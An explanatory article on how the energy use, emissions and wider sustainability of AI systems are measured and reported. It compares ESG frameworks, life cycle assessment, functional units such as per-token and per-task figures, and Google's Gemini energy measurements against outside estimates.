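# Measuring and reporting the sustainability of AI systems: why standards are hard to agree on, and what ESG reporting offers

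## What a sustainability measure for AI has to capture

The sustainability of an AI system covers its effects on the environment and on people. The environmental effects include its use of electricity and water, its greenhouse gas emissions, and the raw materials in its hardware. The social effects include the working conditions of the people who help to make the system, and its impact on those who use it or live near it. Providers (the companies that develop AI models or serve them to others), their customers, governments and researchers all want figures for these effects, but the published figures disagree widely. Estimates for a single query can differ by several orders of magnitude, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which proposes a method for companies to count the greenhouse gas emissions from the AI services they buy. Social effects have no common unit of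 measurement.

Much of the spread comes from what people choose to count. Following one request from start to finish shows these choices most clearly.

### One request, from the keyboard to the power station

When a person types a question into a chatbot, the text travels over the network to a data centre. There the provider's software splits it into tokens, pieces of text that are often only part of a word. Providers usually bill by the token. A host computer with ordinary processors passes the tokens to accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many calculations in parallel. The accelerators use the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, to produce the answer one token at a time. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. The answer then travels back over the network to the user's phone or laptop, which has also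 been using a little power.

Chips account for only part of a data centre's electricity use. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, reports in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Cooling's share varies most, from about 7% in the efficient sites of the largest cloud companies to over 30% in less efficient corporate ones. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, power conversion and lighting.

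Some cooling systems also evaporate water. The matching measure, water usage effectiveness (WUE), is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Many power stations also evaporate water to generate the electricity a request uses, but the data centre's meters don't record it. The request's carbon emissions also depend on the grid. Within the United States alone, the carbon intensity of electricity varies more than five-fold between regions, as *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* points out, so the same question and answer can have very different emissions depending on which data centre handled the request.

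The steps described so far take seconds, but other work began months or years earlier. The provider trained the model by running enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting the parameters until the output was good enough. All later requests benefit from this training, which is more than a single effort because developers build new models out of older ones and run experiments that fail. The chips, the servers and the building also had to be made, and somebody will eventually have to dispose of them. The greenhouse gases from making and disposing of equipment are called its embodied emissions. AI hardware is demanding to make. The high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need takes three times the silicon wafer capacity of conventional memory for the same storage, according to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), and chip factories depend on helium for cooling, with no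 substitute at present for the most advanced chips.

Workers, many of them contractors, also helped make the system by labelling examples for the model to learn from, rating its draft answers and filtering out violent or abusive material. Their pay and conditions are as much a part of making the system as the factory's emissions, but they are much harder to express as a figure per request.

### Measuring a product, reporting on a company

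Life cycle assessment (LCA) is the established method for adding up a product's environmental impacts, from raw materials to disposal. Its international standard, ISO 14040, divides the assessment into four stages.

1. **Goal and scope.** The analyst decides what the study is for and fixes the functional unit, the quantity of service to which the impacts relate (a million tokens generated, say). The analyst also draws the system boundary, the line between the processes that count and those that do not.
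2. **Inventory.** For every process inside the boundary the analyst lists what goes in and what comes out: kilowatt-hours, litres, kilograms of copper. Where several products share a process, as millions of requests share one trained model, this stage needs a rule for dividing it up, called allocation.
3. **Impact assessment.** The analyst converts the inventory into effects. Methane and carbon dioxide, for example, become a single figure in carbon dioxide equivalent.
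4. **Interpretation.** The analyst checks how far the result hangs on the assumptions, and draws conclusions.

For AI, most of the problems arise in the first two stages. Two analysts can both follow the standard and produce totals that are not comparable, because one draws the boundary around the accelerator alone and the other includes cooling, idle machines and a share of training.

An LCA describes a product or service, while a company's sustainability report describes an organisation over a year and has different rules and readers. Investors and companies group the report's contents under the heading ESG (environmental, social and governance). An outside firm may check the figures in a process called assurance, which is similar to a financial audit.

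Most such reports account for greenhouse gases using the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers everything else in its value chain. For a provider that runs its own data centre, emissions from gas turbines it owns on the site fall into Scope 1, those from grid electricity into Scope 2, and those from the manufacture of its chips into Scope 3. An organisation that uses the provider's chatbot counts emissions from the same grid electricity in its own Scope 3, normally under purchased goods and services. This double counting is deliberate, since both companies can do something about the emissions, but it means that adding up company reports does not give AI's total footprint.

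The Protocol has companies calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based figure uses the power contracts and certificates the company has bought. A provider with many clean-energy contracts can therefore publish two very different figures for the same electricity, both correct under the rules.

Company reports also leave out a great deal on purpose, because they cover only "material" matters, and the main frameworks define that word differently. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), whose standards cover social as well as environmental topics, uses impact materiality, under which a company reports its effects on the world. The IFRS sustainability standards, written for investors by the foundation that also oversees international accounting rules, use financial materiality, under which a company reports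 matters that could affect its finances. European Union rules apply both tests, which is called double materiality.

Suppose a data centre draws heavily on the water supply of a dry town. Under GRI, the effect on the town is reason enough to report the water use. Under IFRS, the company has to report it only if it could lose money as a result, for instance because a permit is refused. That condition is becoming easier to meet. The IEA links local worries about the environment and energy bills to cancelled and delayed projects, and cites a count of 20 US data-centre projects, worth an estimated $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

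A product figure and a company figure measure different things, but a company often needs the first to calculate the second. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), a roadmap that brings together experts from the main international standards bodies, recommends reporting both yearly totals, which a company can include in its corporate report, and figures per unit of work, such as per token, which users can use to choose between systems and to record their own use in their accounts. A customer cannot measure the provider's electricity use directly, but it can estimate its own share by multiplying the number of tokens it bought by a per-token figure, if the provider supplies one.

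### Who wants a number, and for what

An engineer choosing between two models wants to know which one does the job with less energy. The comparison has to use the same task and preferably the same hardware. It can leave out much else, including training emissions, because both models already exist and today's choice will not change those emissions.

The customer's sustainability team, by contrast, has to fill in the company's carbon accounts with a fair share of all the emissions behind the service, including some from training the model and some from making the chips. The team needs a figure in tonnes for the year, calculated by a method that an auditor will accept, and the figure can be rough if the method is sound. The engineer's figure would be too small for this purpose. Using the team's figure would mislead the engineer, because much of it would be unrelated to the choice at hand.

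An investor mostly cares about the whole company and its future, including how exposed it is to electricity prices, slow grid connections and new carbon rules. Capital spending by five technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the summary of its 2026 report, and the agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. A per-token figure hardly helps an investor judge whether that money is safe.

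Regulators need figures that they can check and compare across companies. Grid operators also need to know peak power, measured in gigawatts, because the grid has to meet it and an annual total in kilowatt-hours does not reveal it. In Texas, projects seeking large grid connections, most of them data centres, had requested over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, while the state's record peak demand was 85 gigawatts. The IEA warns that developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of this, so even a complete list of applications is a poor forecast of demand.

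Residents of a town next to a data centre want to know how many litres of water that site will take in the driest month, how often its backup generators will run, and what will happen to their bills. A global average is nearly useless to them. An efficiency figure can mislead them, because a provider can truthfully announce that each answer uses a fraction of last year's electricity while the local substation is running out of capacity. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, yet the electricity consumption of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. People run more tasks as each one takes less energy, and newer uses such as video generation and agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text query.

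### How much electricity, and how much of it is AI

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, a little over 1.5% of the world's total. Their consumption grew by 17% that year, while global electricity demand grew by 3% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). In April 2026 the agency's central projection for 2030 was 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand. In its World Energy Outlook, published in November, the agency projects roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*).

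The November outlook also projects that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Their electricity use is projected to double over about the same period, which implies that average emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by around 15%, far too little to offset the growth.

These are totals for all data centres, though people often quote them as totals for AI. Data centres also run email, video streaming, bank records and other online services. The IEA's closest category to AI alone is "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of accelerator servers. In the April projection, these use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level. This implies that they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, so their share of data-centre electricity would rise from a little under a third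 to about half.

Even that is a proxy, because the category sorts buildings by the equipment inside them. The Coalition for Sustainable AI says most training and inference takes place in mixed-use facilities, where AI shares hardware with other work. The IEA also models these totals from server shipments rather than metering them, and for Amazon's cloud business, one of the world's largest operators, it had to infer electricity use from water figures. World averages also hide local differences. Data centres used roughly 5% of US electricity in 2025, about three times the global share.

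The simple chatbot questions followed above account for a small part of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that if every conventional internet search in the world became a simple AI text query, the queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. A measure based on the typical text prompt can be accurate and still miss most of what is driving the growth in electricity use.

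### An early statement of the problem

Separating AI from other computing was already a known difficulty in 2022. That year, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, called for measurement standards in *Measuring the Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Compute and Applications*. Data centres' share of world electricity had been flat at around 1%, and AI was a small fraction of that. The OECD found little evidence on AI's share. Google put machine learning at about 15% of its total energy use over three years, and a large cloud company, unnamed in the report, estimated that 7 to 10% of its business customers' spending on computing infrastructure supported AI.

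The OECD distinguished the direct impacts of making, running and disposing of the equipment from the indirect impacts of what people do with AI, which can be good (a better-managed power grid) or bad (more consumption). It named five gaps: no agreed terms, indicators or reporting requirements existed; too few countries and companies collected data; AI was hard to separate from general computing; studies rarely went beyond operating energy and carbon to cover manufacturing, water or biodiversity; and experts from rich countries did most of the analysis, though the OECD expected poorer countries to bear a disproportionate share of the harm. The report was about the environment, so it did not cover the treatment of workers.

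Others have since worked on the first two gaps. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has issued a recommendation on measurement, and calls for disclosure have come from the United Nations and at the COP31 climate conference. But four years after the OECD report, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* found that companies still had no widely accepted method for counting the emissions from the AI they use, and no agreed functional unit for comparing services.

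## Choosing the unit: per prompt, per token or per task

To compare the efficiency of two AI services, we have to divide each one's total energy use by the amount of service it provided. A chatbot that used 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity last year is more efficient than a rival that used 50 if it answered three times as many questions of the same kind. People disagree about which unit of service to use. For AI, the candidates are the prompt, the token, the image or byte, the completed task and the hour of GPU time.

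The choice of unit depends partly on who is asking. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for applying LCA to machine learning and suggest different functional units for different people. A developer that wants to know the environmental impact of building its models might use a whole set of trained models as the unit. Someone who only uses the models might use a batch of answered queries.

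### Four questions, and a refrigerator

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, now offers official guidance on the functional unit in its *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026). The document has the same technical content as the International Telecommunication Union's Recommendation L.1801. The unit has to name a function and a quantity that measures it. ETSI also takes four questions from an older LCA handbook: what does the product do, how much of it, for how long, and how well?

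All four questions can be answered for an ordinary refrigerator. It provides cooling space for food (what), 200 litres of it (how much), for ten years (how long), at 5°C (how well). ETSI then adds AI to the refrigerator. In basic mode, it works like an ordinary refrigerator. In enhanced mode, AI adjusts the temperature to suit the contents and the owner's preferences, which keeps food fresh for longer and may save electricity.

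For the same refrigerator, whether the AI counts depends on how the unit is worded. If the unit is ten years of cooling "under the basic mode only", the analyst should leave the AI out. If it is ten years under the enhanced mode only, the analyst must include the AI, with a suitable share of the impact of any equipment it uses. If the unit doesn't mention a mode, the analyst should include the AI according to how people typically use the refrigerator, which may be a mixture of the two modes. A manufacturer that wanted to keep a data centre out of its product's footprint could choose the first wording and still follow the guidance, even if most of its customers used the enhanced mode.

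ETSI's examples for AI systems have more trouble with the four questions. An annex checks them one by one:

| Example of a unit | How much? | How long? | How well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation: numbers of prompt and generated tokens | Yes | Not relevant | Not covered |
| Image or video generation: bytes | Yes | Not relevant | Implied by the bytes |
| Speech recognition: bytes of recording | Yes | Not relevant | Implied by the bytes |
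| Network management: predicting traffic to switch equipment on and off | No, it depends on the traffic | Would help comparisons | Hard to define |

According to the annex, the quality of text is difficult to define. It lists possible criteria, such as whether the text is easy to read, grammatical, interesting or free of hallucinations (things the model has made up), but doesn't choose among them. Analysts should add quality to the unit themselves, based on the requirements for the system they are studying. Two careful analysts could therefore choose different units for the same chatbot.

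Energy per byte is a less convincing measure than the table suggests. The same picture takes up far more bytes in an uncompressed file than in a compressed one, although the model does the same work to generate it. A provider could halve its energy per byte by switching to a file format twice as large, without saving any electricity. In speech recognition, the bytes counted are those of the input recording, so a garbled transcript counts the same as a perfect one.

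Video makes the choice harder still, because a film producer wants a usable shot and may discard many attempts before getting one. Energy per generated clip would leave out those attempts unless somebody counted them. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), funded by the BBC, Netflix, Sky and Spotify, treats the functional unit, the boundary and allocation as separate measurement problems, and includes a case study of a visual-effects production. Studios may also reach a model through an intermediary, such as Google's Veo through Leonardo, so the records they would need can be spread over several companies.

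### Per prompt

The prompt is the easiest unit for the public to understand. Google's published figure is for the median text prompt to its Gemini app. But prompts range from "thanks" to a request to summarise a 300-page contract. Fernandez and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Google's energy figures are hard to compare because it is unclear what work the models were doing. ETSI allows that a figure per prompt may qualify as a functional unit if it includes the full life cycle. That would settle what the figure covers, but prompts would still vary in size.

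A benchmark can avoid this problem by giving every model the same prompts. One such benchmark is AI Energy Score, a project led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce. It covers ten tasks, from text generation to image captioning, each with 1,000 items drawn equally from three existing datasets. All the models run on Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the project ranks them by the energy those GPUs use. For text generation, it sorts the models into three classes by size, so that small models are compared only with other small ones.

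The project also awards one to five stars. It divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, and models in the lowest band get five stars. Models with the same rating can therefore differ widely. In one class on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, Qwen3-0.6B used 547 watt-hours per 1,000 queries and Hunyuan-1.8B used 1,479, or 2.7 times as much. Both have five stars because the least efficient model in the class, SmolLM3-3B, used over 12,000. SmolLM3-3B has only 3 billion parameters but used more energy than the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A model can also lose a star when more efficient models join the list, even if its own energy use hasn't changed.

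In December 2025 the project published its best-known result, on reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Fortune (2025) reported that, across 1,000 written prompts, these models used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked this ability or had it switched off. Bloomberg's version of the same story, *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gives 100 times. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* also puts the average at about 30 times the baseline, and the worst case at 113 times.

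The ratio is probably more reliable than the watt-hour figures used to calculate it. The benchmark runs one request at a time, while commercial services process many together and use less energy per request. This inflates the figures for both kinds of model, though not necessarily by the same factor. The benchmark also doesn't score the answers, and people use reasoning models to get better answers.

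With agents, the number of prompts is an even worse guide to the amount of computing. A person may type one sentence, and the agent then plans, searches, calls other software, checks its own work and tries again. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts this at 5 to 50 or more model calls per request, but it gives no source, so the range should be treated as an informed guess. If it is roughly right, a company that counts each request as one ordinary query will in many cases understate the computing by a factor of ten or more.

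### Per token

Counting tokens deals with some of this. A long document has more tokens than a short one, and an agent's hidden calls use tokens that the provider can log. ETSI's example for text separately counts "thinking tokens", which a reasoning model writes before its answer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens as the standard unit for inference, largely because companies already track tokens to control their costs.

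However, each developer has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so the same paragraph may be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. If both models use the same energy to process it, the second appears to use 23% less energy per token. The white paper accepts this flaw on the grounds that other uncertainties, such as training emissions and the carbon intensity of the grid, are usually larger.

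The difference between input and output matters more. A model processes all its input tokens in parallel, in a single pass called prefill. It then generates its output one token at a time, in a stage called decode, and the chip spends most of that stage fetching the model's parameters from memory. Output tokens therefore use more energy, but estimates of how much more vary widely. The white paper's default is three times as much, a ratio from a 2024 study.

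Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, measured much larger ratios. They ran two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. They measured the energy for reading prompts of different lengths, then had the models write 128 tokens after each prompt and subtracted the energy for reading. With ordinary software, an output token used roughly 150 to 230 times as much energy as an input token. With software built for efficient serving, the ratio was about 850 for short prompts and 750 for very long ones. The efficient software has the higher ratio because it uses so little energy for reading. The tests handled one request at a time. Serving many together would probably narrow the gap, since the requests would share the energy used to fetch the parameters. The paper also cites another study that found a ratio of 11.

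When a model summarises a 10,000-token document in 500 tokens, reading the document accounts for 87% of the energy if an output token uses 3 times as much energy as an input token. That share falls to about 65% at a ratio of 11, 12% at 150 and less than 3% at 750. A company that wants to cut its energy use would shorten its documents at a ratio of 3 and its summaries at a ratio of 750.

Other measurements mostly show that output uses more energy than input. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that reading the prompt, known as prefill, used a negligible amount of energy, while each generated token added about 1.72 joules in its set-up. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues, however, that prefill is becoming more important because newer systems give models longer inputs. Both can be right, because the balance depends on the request. Even if an output token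 uses 150 times as much energy as an input token, input uses more in total once a request has more than 150 input tokens for each output token, as when somebody asks a yes-or-no question about a long report.

Energy per token varies even for a single model. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compared two workloads in which Deepseek-6.7B wrote answers of similar length from inputs of different sizes. Energy per token averaged 5.22 joules with the shorter inputs and 8.59 joules with the longer ones, or 64.5% more.

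Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, explain this kind of variation with a simple model:

energy of a request = fixed energy + (number of output tokens × energy per step)

The fixed part of the energy use covers reading the prompt and setting up. In one test, 16 requests ran together on a small model, each with about 4,000 tokens of input. With 10-token answers, the batch used 1.19 kilojoules, or 7.46 joules per output token. With 512-token answers, it used 5.93 kilojoules, but only 0.72 joules per output token. These results imply a fixed amount of about 1.1 kilojoules for the batch, plus about 0.6 joules for each output token. The longer answers used five times as much energy in total, but they look ten times as efficient per token because the fixed energy is spread over more tokens.

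Cached input also complicates per-token estimates. When a request repeats text that the model has recently processed, the provider can reuse the stored results, which takes less energy than computing them again. An agent that reads the same 10,000-token file at each of 20 steps uses 200,000 input tokens, most of which could come from the cache. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* lets companies apply a separate factor to cached tokens if the provider supplies one. Without it, counting cached tokens at the full rate overstates the agent's emissions. But fixed factors also tend to undercount long inputs, according to the paper, because the energy needed to process an input grows faster than its length. The overall estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

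### Per completed task, or per GPU-hour

People use models to complete tasks, but a model that uses 2,000 tokens for an answer that another gives in 200 can still look efficient per token. Measuring energy per completed task would correct this, and could also change how reasoning models compare with ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary model uses one unit of energy per attempt and solves 2% of a set of hard problems, while a reasoning model uses 30 units and solves 90%. The ordinary model then uses 50 units per solved problem and the reasoning model about 33. On easy questions that both get right, the reasoning model uses 30 times as much energy per correct answer.

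Vellaisamy and colleagues limited three reasoning models to 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens of reasoning on mathematics and science questions. The limit that gave the most benefit per joule varied with the model and the questions, and it wasn't necessarily the one that gave the most accurate answers.

Most office work, unlike a mathematics problem, has no answer that anyone can check. As a compromise, *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) keeps the token as the unit but counts only tokens that meet set conditions for workload, speed and quality. It measures quality with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. In the paper's experiments, these scores matched human preferences better than the other measures did. Somebody still has to choose the reward model and the pass mark, and either choice could change which system ranks first. *Estimating GHG Emissions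 from AI Use* considers emissions per completed task a possible future unit, but concludes that nobody yet has a measure of output quality that an auditor could check. For now, the choice is between tokens, which are easy to count but only loosely related to value, and tasks, which are closer to what the customer wants but much harder to verify.

Training has no requests to count, so the white paper suggests GPU-hours, the unit in which developers already buy and track computing. Meta, for example, reports 7 million GPU-hours for its Llama 3.3 70B model. GPU-hours measure the input to training, not its output. Reports also need to state the type of chip, because an hour on a new accelerator can involve far more computing, and more electricity, than an hour on an old one.

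### The typical request and the average one

Whatever the unit, anyone publishing a figure has to choose between the median and the mean. If 90 out of 100 requests are short questions that use 0.3 watt-hours each and the other 10 are agent jobs that use 30 watt-hours each, the median is 0.3 watt-hours, which fairly describes a typical request. But the total is 327 watt-hours, so the mean is 3.27, and the agent jobs account for over 90% of the energy. A company that multiplied the median by its number of requests would report 30 watt-hours, less than a tenth of the true amount.

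*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* expects real workloads to be skewed in this way, and leaves open whether companies should report a mean, a median or a range. Carbon accounts should use the mean, since only the mean multiplied by the number of requests gives the total. But a few extreme jobs can move the mean sharply from one month to the next, and a provider's mean is only useful to a customer whose mix of work resembles that of the provider's other customers. A bank that runs agents all night would need separate figures for agents and for chat.

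### When the unit improves and the total grows

A figure per unit, often called an intensity, can fall while the total rises, as AI's recent growth has shown. Some specialists therefore object to making efficiency the goal at all. For *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack*, Lenoir and Parker (2025) interviewed nine experts, six in France and three in the United States, who had worked on measuring AI's footprint or had influenced the standards for it. Several had belonged to a working group on "frugal AI" at AFNOR, the French standards body.

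The AFNOR group distinguished efficiency from frugality. Efficiency means using the fewest resources for each unit of a desired output, while frugality means starting from the limit on resources and considering whether a smaller or different output would be good enough. An AI that searches for new oil fields could score very well on any measure per token or per task if it used little data and computing, but one interviewee recalled the group asking whether such a system could count as frugal.

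The interviewees also disagreed about what numbers are for. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to show software developers almost any figure, because they currently see none and so don't think about emissions. An interviewee from a French environmental group complained that companies use the need for better measurement as an excuse to delay steps they already know would help. The sample of nine people, most of them in one country, is too small and narrow to show how common either view is, but the objection to efficiency figures rests on arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

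The usual reply to the objection that intensities hide growth is to report the total as well, as the Coalition for Sustainable AI recommends. With both figures, a reader can see whether a provider's total rose because its systems became less efficient or because people used them more. From an engineering perspective, Vellaisamy and colleagues similarly conclude that operators should track the energy of whole requests as well as energy per token, since energy per token can fall while energy per request rises.

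The unit alone doesn't show whether the work needed AI, but its wording can help answer that question. ETSI's method allows an AI system to be compared with an alternative without AI, as long as the same functional unit fits both. A chatbot that plans train journeys can't be compared with a printed timetable per million tokens, because the timetable doesn't generate any. The unit "one train journey planned" would fit both.

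## Drawing the boundary around a running model

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity by one method of counting and 0.10 by another. The two methods differ in which machines they count and which data centres they sample. Neither includes the energy used to train the model.

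Most measurements of a running model start from the same formula, which Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, give in their review of the methods:

energy = power × running time × PUE

The power reading depends on where the analyst takes it. Nvidia's software reports the power of a GPU alone, and a tool from Intel estimates the power of the main processor and its memory. A controller on the motherboard measures the whole server, a power strip measures the rack, and the main meter measures the building. Readings taken further out include more of the electricity used, but make it harder to tell which job used it.

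### From the chip to the building

Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours has four components. The largest is the energy accelerators use while processing prompts, at 0.14 watt-hours, or 58%. A measurement of the chips alone includes only this component.

The host computer's processors and memory add 0.06 watt-hours. Adding a standard percentage for the host is less reliable than measuring its energy use, because published figures differ. The AI Energy Score benchmark suggests adding 30% to its GPU figures, but at Google the host adds over 40%. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts the host at 10 to 20% of a server's power, while Google's figures give about 30%.

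Idle machines add another 0.02 watt-hours. Google keeps spare servers running so that it can answer quickly when traffic peaks or other machines fail. These servers haven't answered any prompts, so a benchmark needn't include them, but the service would be slower and less reliable without them. How much they add depends on the service. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study published in Joule in 2026, adds 31% to cover the daily rise and fall in demand, spare servers and networking.

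Cooling and power losses account for the last 0.02 watt-hours. They are small because Google's data centres have an average PUE of 1.09. If the same computers were in a building with a PUE of 1.45, the prompt would use about 0.32 watt-hours. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, a tool for estimating the energy use of closed models, applies 1.45 by default as the US average.

Google's own figures imply that total energy is about 1.7 times chip energy. The ratio is probably higher for many other operators. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, which would make total energy more than twice chip energy.

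### How Google metered Gemini

Only a service's operator can measure it this way. Elsworth and colleagues listed the models behind the Gemini app and matched each one to the machines that ran it. They measured power at the machines' power supplies, separately for hosts and accelerators, and recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model and how much of that time it was idle. They then added the site's overhead and divided the total by the number of prompts, over periods of a day or longer.

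The 0.10 figure follows the narrower approach of earlier research. Leaving out the host, the idle machines and the building overhead lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14. The rest of the drop comes from using data only from the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, which the engineers did to mimic a benchmark on a very busy machine. The paper presents the full figure as 2.4 times the narrow one, but the omitted layers account for only a factor of 1.7.

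The wider boundary still excludes the user's device and the network outside Google, on the grounds that Google doesn't control them. It also excludes data storage and the network inside the data centre, the latter of which the engineers estimate to be negligible for a text prompt. The figure covers only text prompts, not images or video.

"Median" also has an unusual meaning here, because the method produces an average for each model rather than a reading for each prompt. The engineers rank the models by average energy per prompt, count prompts from the lowest average up until they reach half the total, and publish the average of the model they have reached. If 55% of prompts went to a light model averaging 0.2 watt-hours and 45% to a heavy one averaging 3, the published figure would be 0.2, although the mean over all prompts would be almost 1.5.

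This matters for the paper's best-known result, a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. But if Google had moved most of its users from a large model to a small one during the year, the median would have dropped sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. The paper says that Google makes smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, for serving users, but not how traffic was divided between models. A shift to smaller models would still save energy, but it wouldn't make any given model 33 times as efficient.

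*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* wrongly gives the fall in energy use as 47-fold. Google's paper gives that figure for the fall in market-based emissions from electricity, which reflects both the energy saving and cleaner power.

### The models beside the main one

A chatbot's answer may involve several models. A classifier may check the question for dangerous content, a router may choose which model answers, and another classifier may check the result before the user sees it. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* therefore distinguishes the energy boundary (which equipment to count) from the workload boundary (which computing steps to count). An analyst who counts only the main model's work can underestimate emissions even after including every fan and spare server.

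Google's list of models includes the ones that score, rank, classify and route prompts. But its paper doesn't report how much energy these models use, so nobody can use it to correct a figure that leaves them out. Oviedo and colleagues count only the main model. They treat an agent's work as a series of queries and leave out the energy used to coordinate the steps and run the tools the agent calls.

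The omission probably matters little for a simple question, because a classifier can be much smaller than the model it protects. It could matter a lot for an agent that spends several minutes searching the web and running code on ordinary servers. Routing can save far more energy than it uses. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that switching off reasoning for questions that don't need it can cut the energy per query by a factor of five or more. Measuring one model at a time would miss that saving.

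### Estimating Gemini from outside

Researchers without access to Google's meters must infer energy use from what they can observe. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for doing this. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites its result of roughly 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours for a medium Gemini prompt, which is seven to nine times Google's figure.

Their method starts with how long a model's public interface takes to begin answering and how many tokens per second it then produces, which together give the time for one answer. The researchers divide the power of the server they believe the model runs on by the number of requests they believe the server handles at once, then multiply the result by the answer time and the PUE. For large models whose makers don't disclose the size, such as GPT-4o, they assume a server with eight GPUs and a maximum power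 of 10.2 kilowatts, shared by eight requests. Since the server rarely draws its maximum, each request accounts for about 650 watts, or 730 after multiplying by the PUE. An answer that takes ten seconds then comes to about 2 watt-hours.

Jegham and colleagues include the host and the building overhead but leave out idle machines. Their boundary is slightly narrower than Google's and should give a lower figure, so it can't be the reason their Gemini estimate is so much higher than Google's.

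Prompt length probably explains part of the gap. A medium prompt in the study has 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, while Google doesn't disclose the length of its median prompt. For GPT-4o, the same method gives 0.42 watt-hours for a short prompt with 300 tokens of output and 1.21 for a medium one. If Gemini scales similarly and Google's median prompt is short, the estimate would fall to about 0.6 to 0.8 watt-hours, still two to three times Google's figure.

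The assumption that the server handles eight requests at a time could explain the rest. The researchers chose that number because most models start to answer within a second, which suggests that servers process requests in small groups. But if 64 requests shared the server at about the same power, the ten-second answer would use 0.25 watt-hours instead of 2.

The method also assumes that slower answers use more energy, but they can use less. Jegham and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini ran 60% slower on OpenAI's own service than the larger GPT-4o. They concluded that OpenAI was running it on older chips, so they estimated that it used 0.42 watt-hours for a short prompt, the same as GPT-4o. That may be right, but OpenAI could instead have been putting more requests on each server, which slows every answer down while reducing the energy each one uses.

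### Why batching and caching matter so much

Handling many requests together, called batching, saves energy because the requests share each fetch of the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a server draws 5 kilowatts while it answers one person at 100 tokens per second. A 300-token answer takes three seconds and uses about 4.2 watt-hours. Now suppose it answers 50 people at once, at 60 tokens per second each, and draws 7 kilowatts. Everyone waits five seconds instead of three, but each answer uses only about 0.19 watt-hours, less than a twentieth as much.

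To write each new token, the model needs intermediate results for all the text before it. The serving software stores these results in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them at every step. The cache takes up memory, which limits how many requests fit in a batch, so managing it well allows larger batches.

Oviedo and colleagues estimated energy use with these techniques in place. They combined Nvidia's speed tests of fully loaded servers with typical server power and PUE, then simulated 10,000 queries with answers of varying length. For three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median query used 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half used between 0.16 and 0.60. Long reasoning queries, with a median of 5,000 output tokens, used 3.91 watt-hours.

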